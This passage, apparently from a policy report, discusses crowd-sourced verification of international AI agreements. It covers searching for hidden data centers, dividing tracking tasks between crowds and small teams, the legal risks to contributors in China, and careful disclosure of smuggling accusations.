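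Secret data centers would be harder to find if they were small. Scher and Thiergart consider a country that splits 100,000 H100s among 20 data centers. Each would need about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Training might cost more, but they think a government could afford a 30% increase. They expect searches to be more useful if only sites with over 50,000 chips matter.

A crowd could contribute most at the start of an agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that if inspectors track every new chip from the factory, the search only has to find chips made before the agreement began. Volunteers can keep using satellite images without the other country's permission, while drones need access to its airspace and power records need cooperation from its utilities.

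Public scrutiny can also force a violator to take steps that expose it in other ways. Baker and colleagues give the example of a country that builds a data center underwater to hide it from satellites. Few companies have experience with such projects, and their employees could become whistleblowers or intelligence sources.

In these designs, governments or an official inspection body would still handle the human sources. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs and interviews relatively ready to use, while the technical layers need more research. Meta listed 529 contributors to its Llama 3 models, so a large secret project could have many potential witnesses. The number of witnesses may fall as AI does more of the work.

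In a dispute, open-source evidence has one advantage over secret intelligence: other countries can check it. Baker and colleagues note that third parties find intelligence claims harder to verify. A government could use secret information to locate a site, then support its claim with commercial images without revealing its source, though the images would only justify an inspection.

### Which work suits a crowd?

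A task suits a crowd if organizers can divide it into small parts and a second person can catch mistakes before they do harm.

| Task | Who should do it | Known cost or main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Searching satellite images | Crowd | Free for coarse images, and $200 for the sharp one in the Abilene trial |
| Reading local notices | Crowd | About $2 to $3 per filing in the AI registry project |
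| Translating | Crowd, with a second reader | Knowledge of Chinese and of technical terms |
| Checking calculations | Crowd | A published spreadsheet |
| Grading sources | Small team | One consistent standard, and sometimes a source's real name |
| Deciding what to release | Small team | Legal advice and someone who accepts responsibility |
| Making final estimates | Small team | Someone who can defend the assumptions and correct mistakes |

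The easiest way to reduce missed notices is to have two people read the same ones separately. If each misses 20% of the relevant notices, both will miss only about 4%, provided their mistakes are unrelated. But if neither knows a technical term, they will miss the same notices.

A small team should still collect other people's numbers before making a final estimate. The team needs to make the final decision itself, because someone has to exclude fake entries and notice when several contributors have used the same source. Organizers should also budget for their own time, because someone has to recruit contributors and check their work, even when they volunteer.

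Governments could help the teams without giving them secrets. BIS could publish the number of chips exported under license each quarter, without naming buyers. An agency could also compare many old public estimates with classified figures and release only the average error. This would give the teams some of the feedback they lack, though the agency would have to make sure nobody could work out the classified figures from the average error.

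### Risks to people in China

China's counter-espionage law, revised in 2023, covers state secrets as well as other documents, data and materials "related to national security and interests", a category it doesn't define. Police can detain someone for up to 15 days even if the act isn't a crime. Under China's criminal law, illegally providing state secrets or intelligence to foreigners can bring a life sentence in the most serious cases.

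People who aren't spies face these risks too. In March 2023, Chinese police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American company that investigates businesses for clients, and detained five Chinese employees. China released them two years later.

A purchasing notice may be harmless on a university's website but not in a foreign database of military chip purchases. Trackers therefore can't assume that a contributor in China is safe just because the material is public. They shouldn't ask anyone there to photograph a data center, visit a company's office or lend a Chinese phone number to open a restricted database. Contributors abroad may also have relatives in China who could be put at risk. A pseudonym only partly protects a contributor if the project keeps email addresses or login records, so organizers should collect as little personal information as possible.

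Working closely with a foreign government can increase the danger to a project's contributors. If a US agency tells a project what to look for, Chinese authorities could more easily accuse the project's contributors of spying, including those who didn't know about the arrangement. A project with contributors in China is safer if it chooses its own questions and publishes its results for everyone, including the agencies.

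### Accusations and disclosure

A wrong accusation of smuggling can make a person lose their job or a company lose customers, whereas a wrong estimate of a building's power does little harm. The Boston case shows how quickly a crowd can accuse someone based on a resemblance. Companies can also sue for defamation, and a volunteer may have no lawyer.

Trackers can reduce this risk by separating claims about a site from claims about people. A team may have good evidence that a data center has 200 MW of power but only a guess about who uses it. It can publish the power estimate and either withhold the guess or label it clearly as a guess, as Epoch AI did with ByteDance at Ulanqab. Before naming a company as a possible smuggler, the team should ask the company for comment and check for lawful explanations, such as old stock or a licensed sale. Private individuals need stronger protection, and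 volunteers shouldn't discuss their possible guilt in an open forum.

Publishing a finding lets others correct it, but it also warns the people involved. If a volunteer finds a shipment that hasn't left port, a private report may let customs officers stop it, while a public post gives the smuggler time to change the route. But BIS already has more leads than it can handle and may never reply to a private report.

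Software security researchers face a similar choice when they find a flaw, and many report it privately, then publish after a fixed period, often 90 days. A tracker could do the same with a suspected shipment and remove personal details before publication. The deadline shouldn't be automatic, since publishing could still endanger a source or accuse the wrong person. Trackers usually have little reason to delay reporting on a finished data center or a published model once a second person has checked the work.
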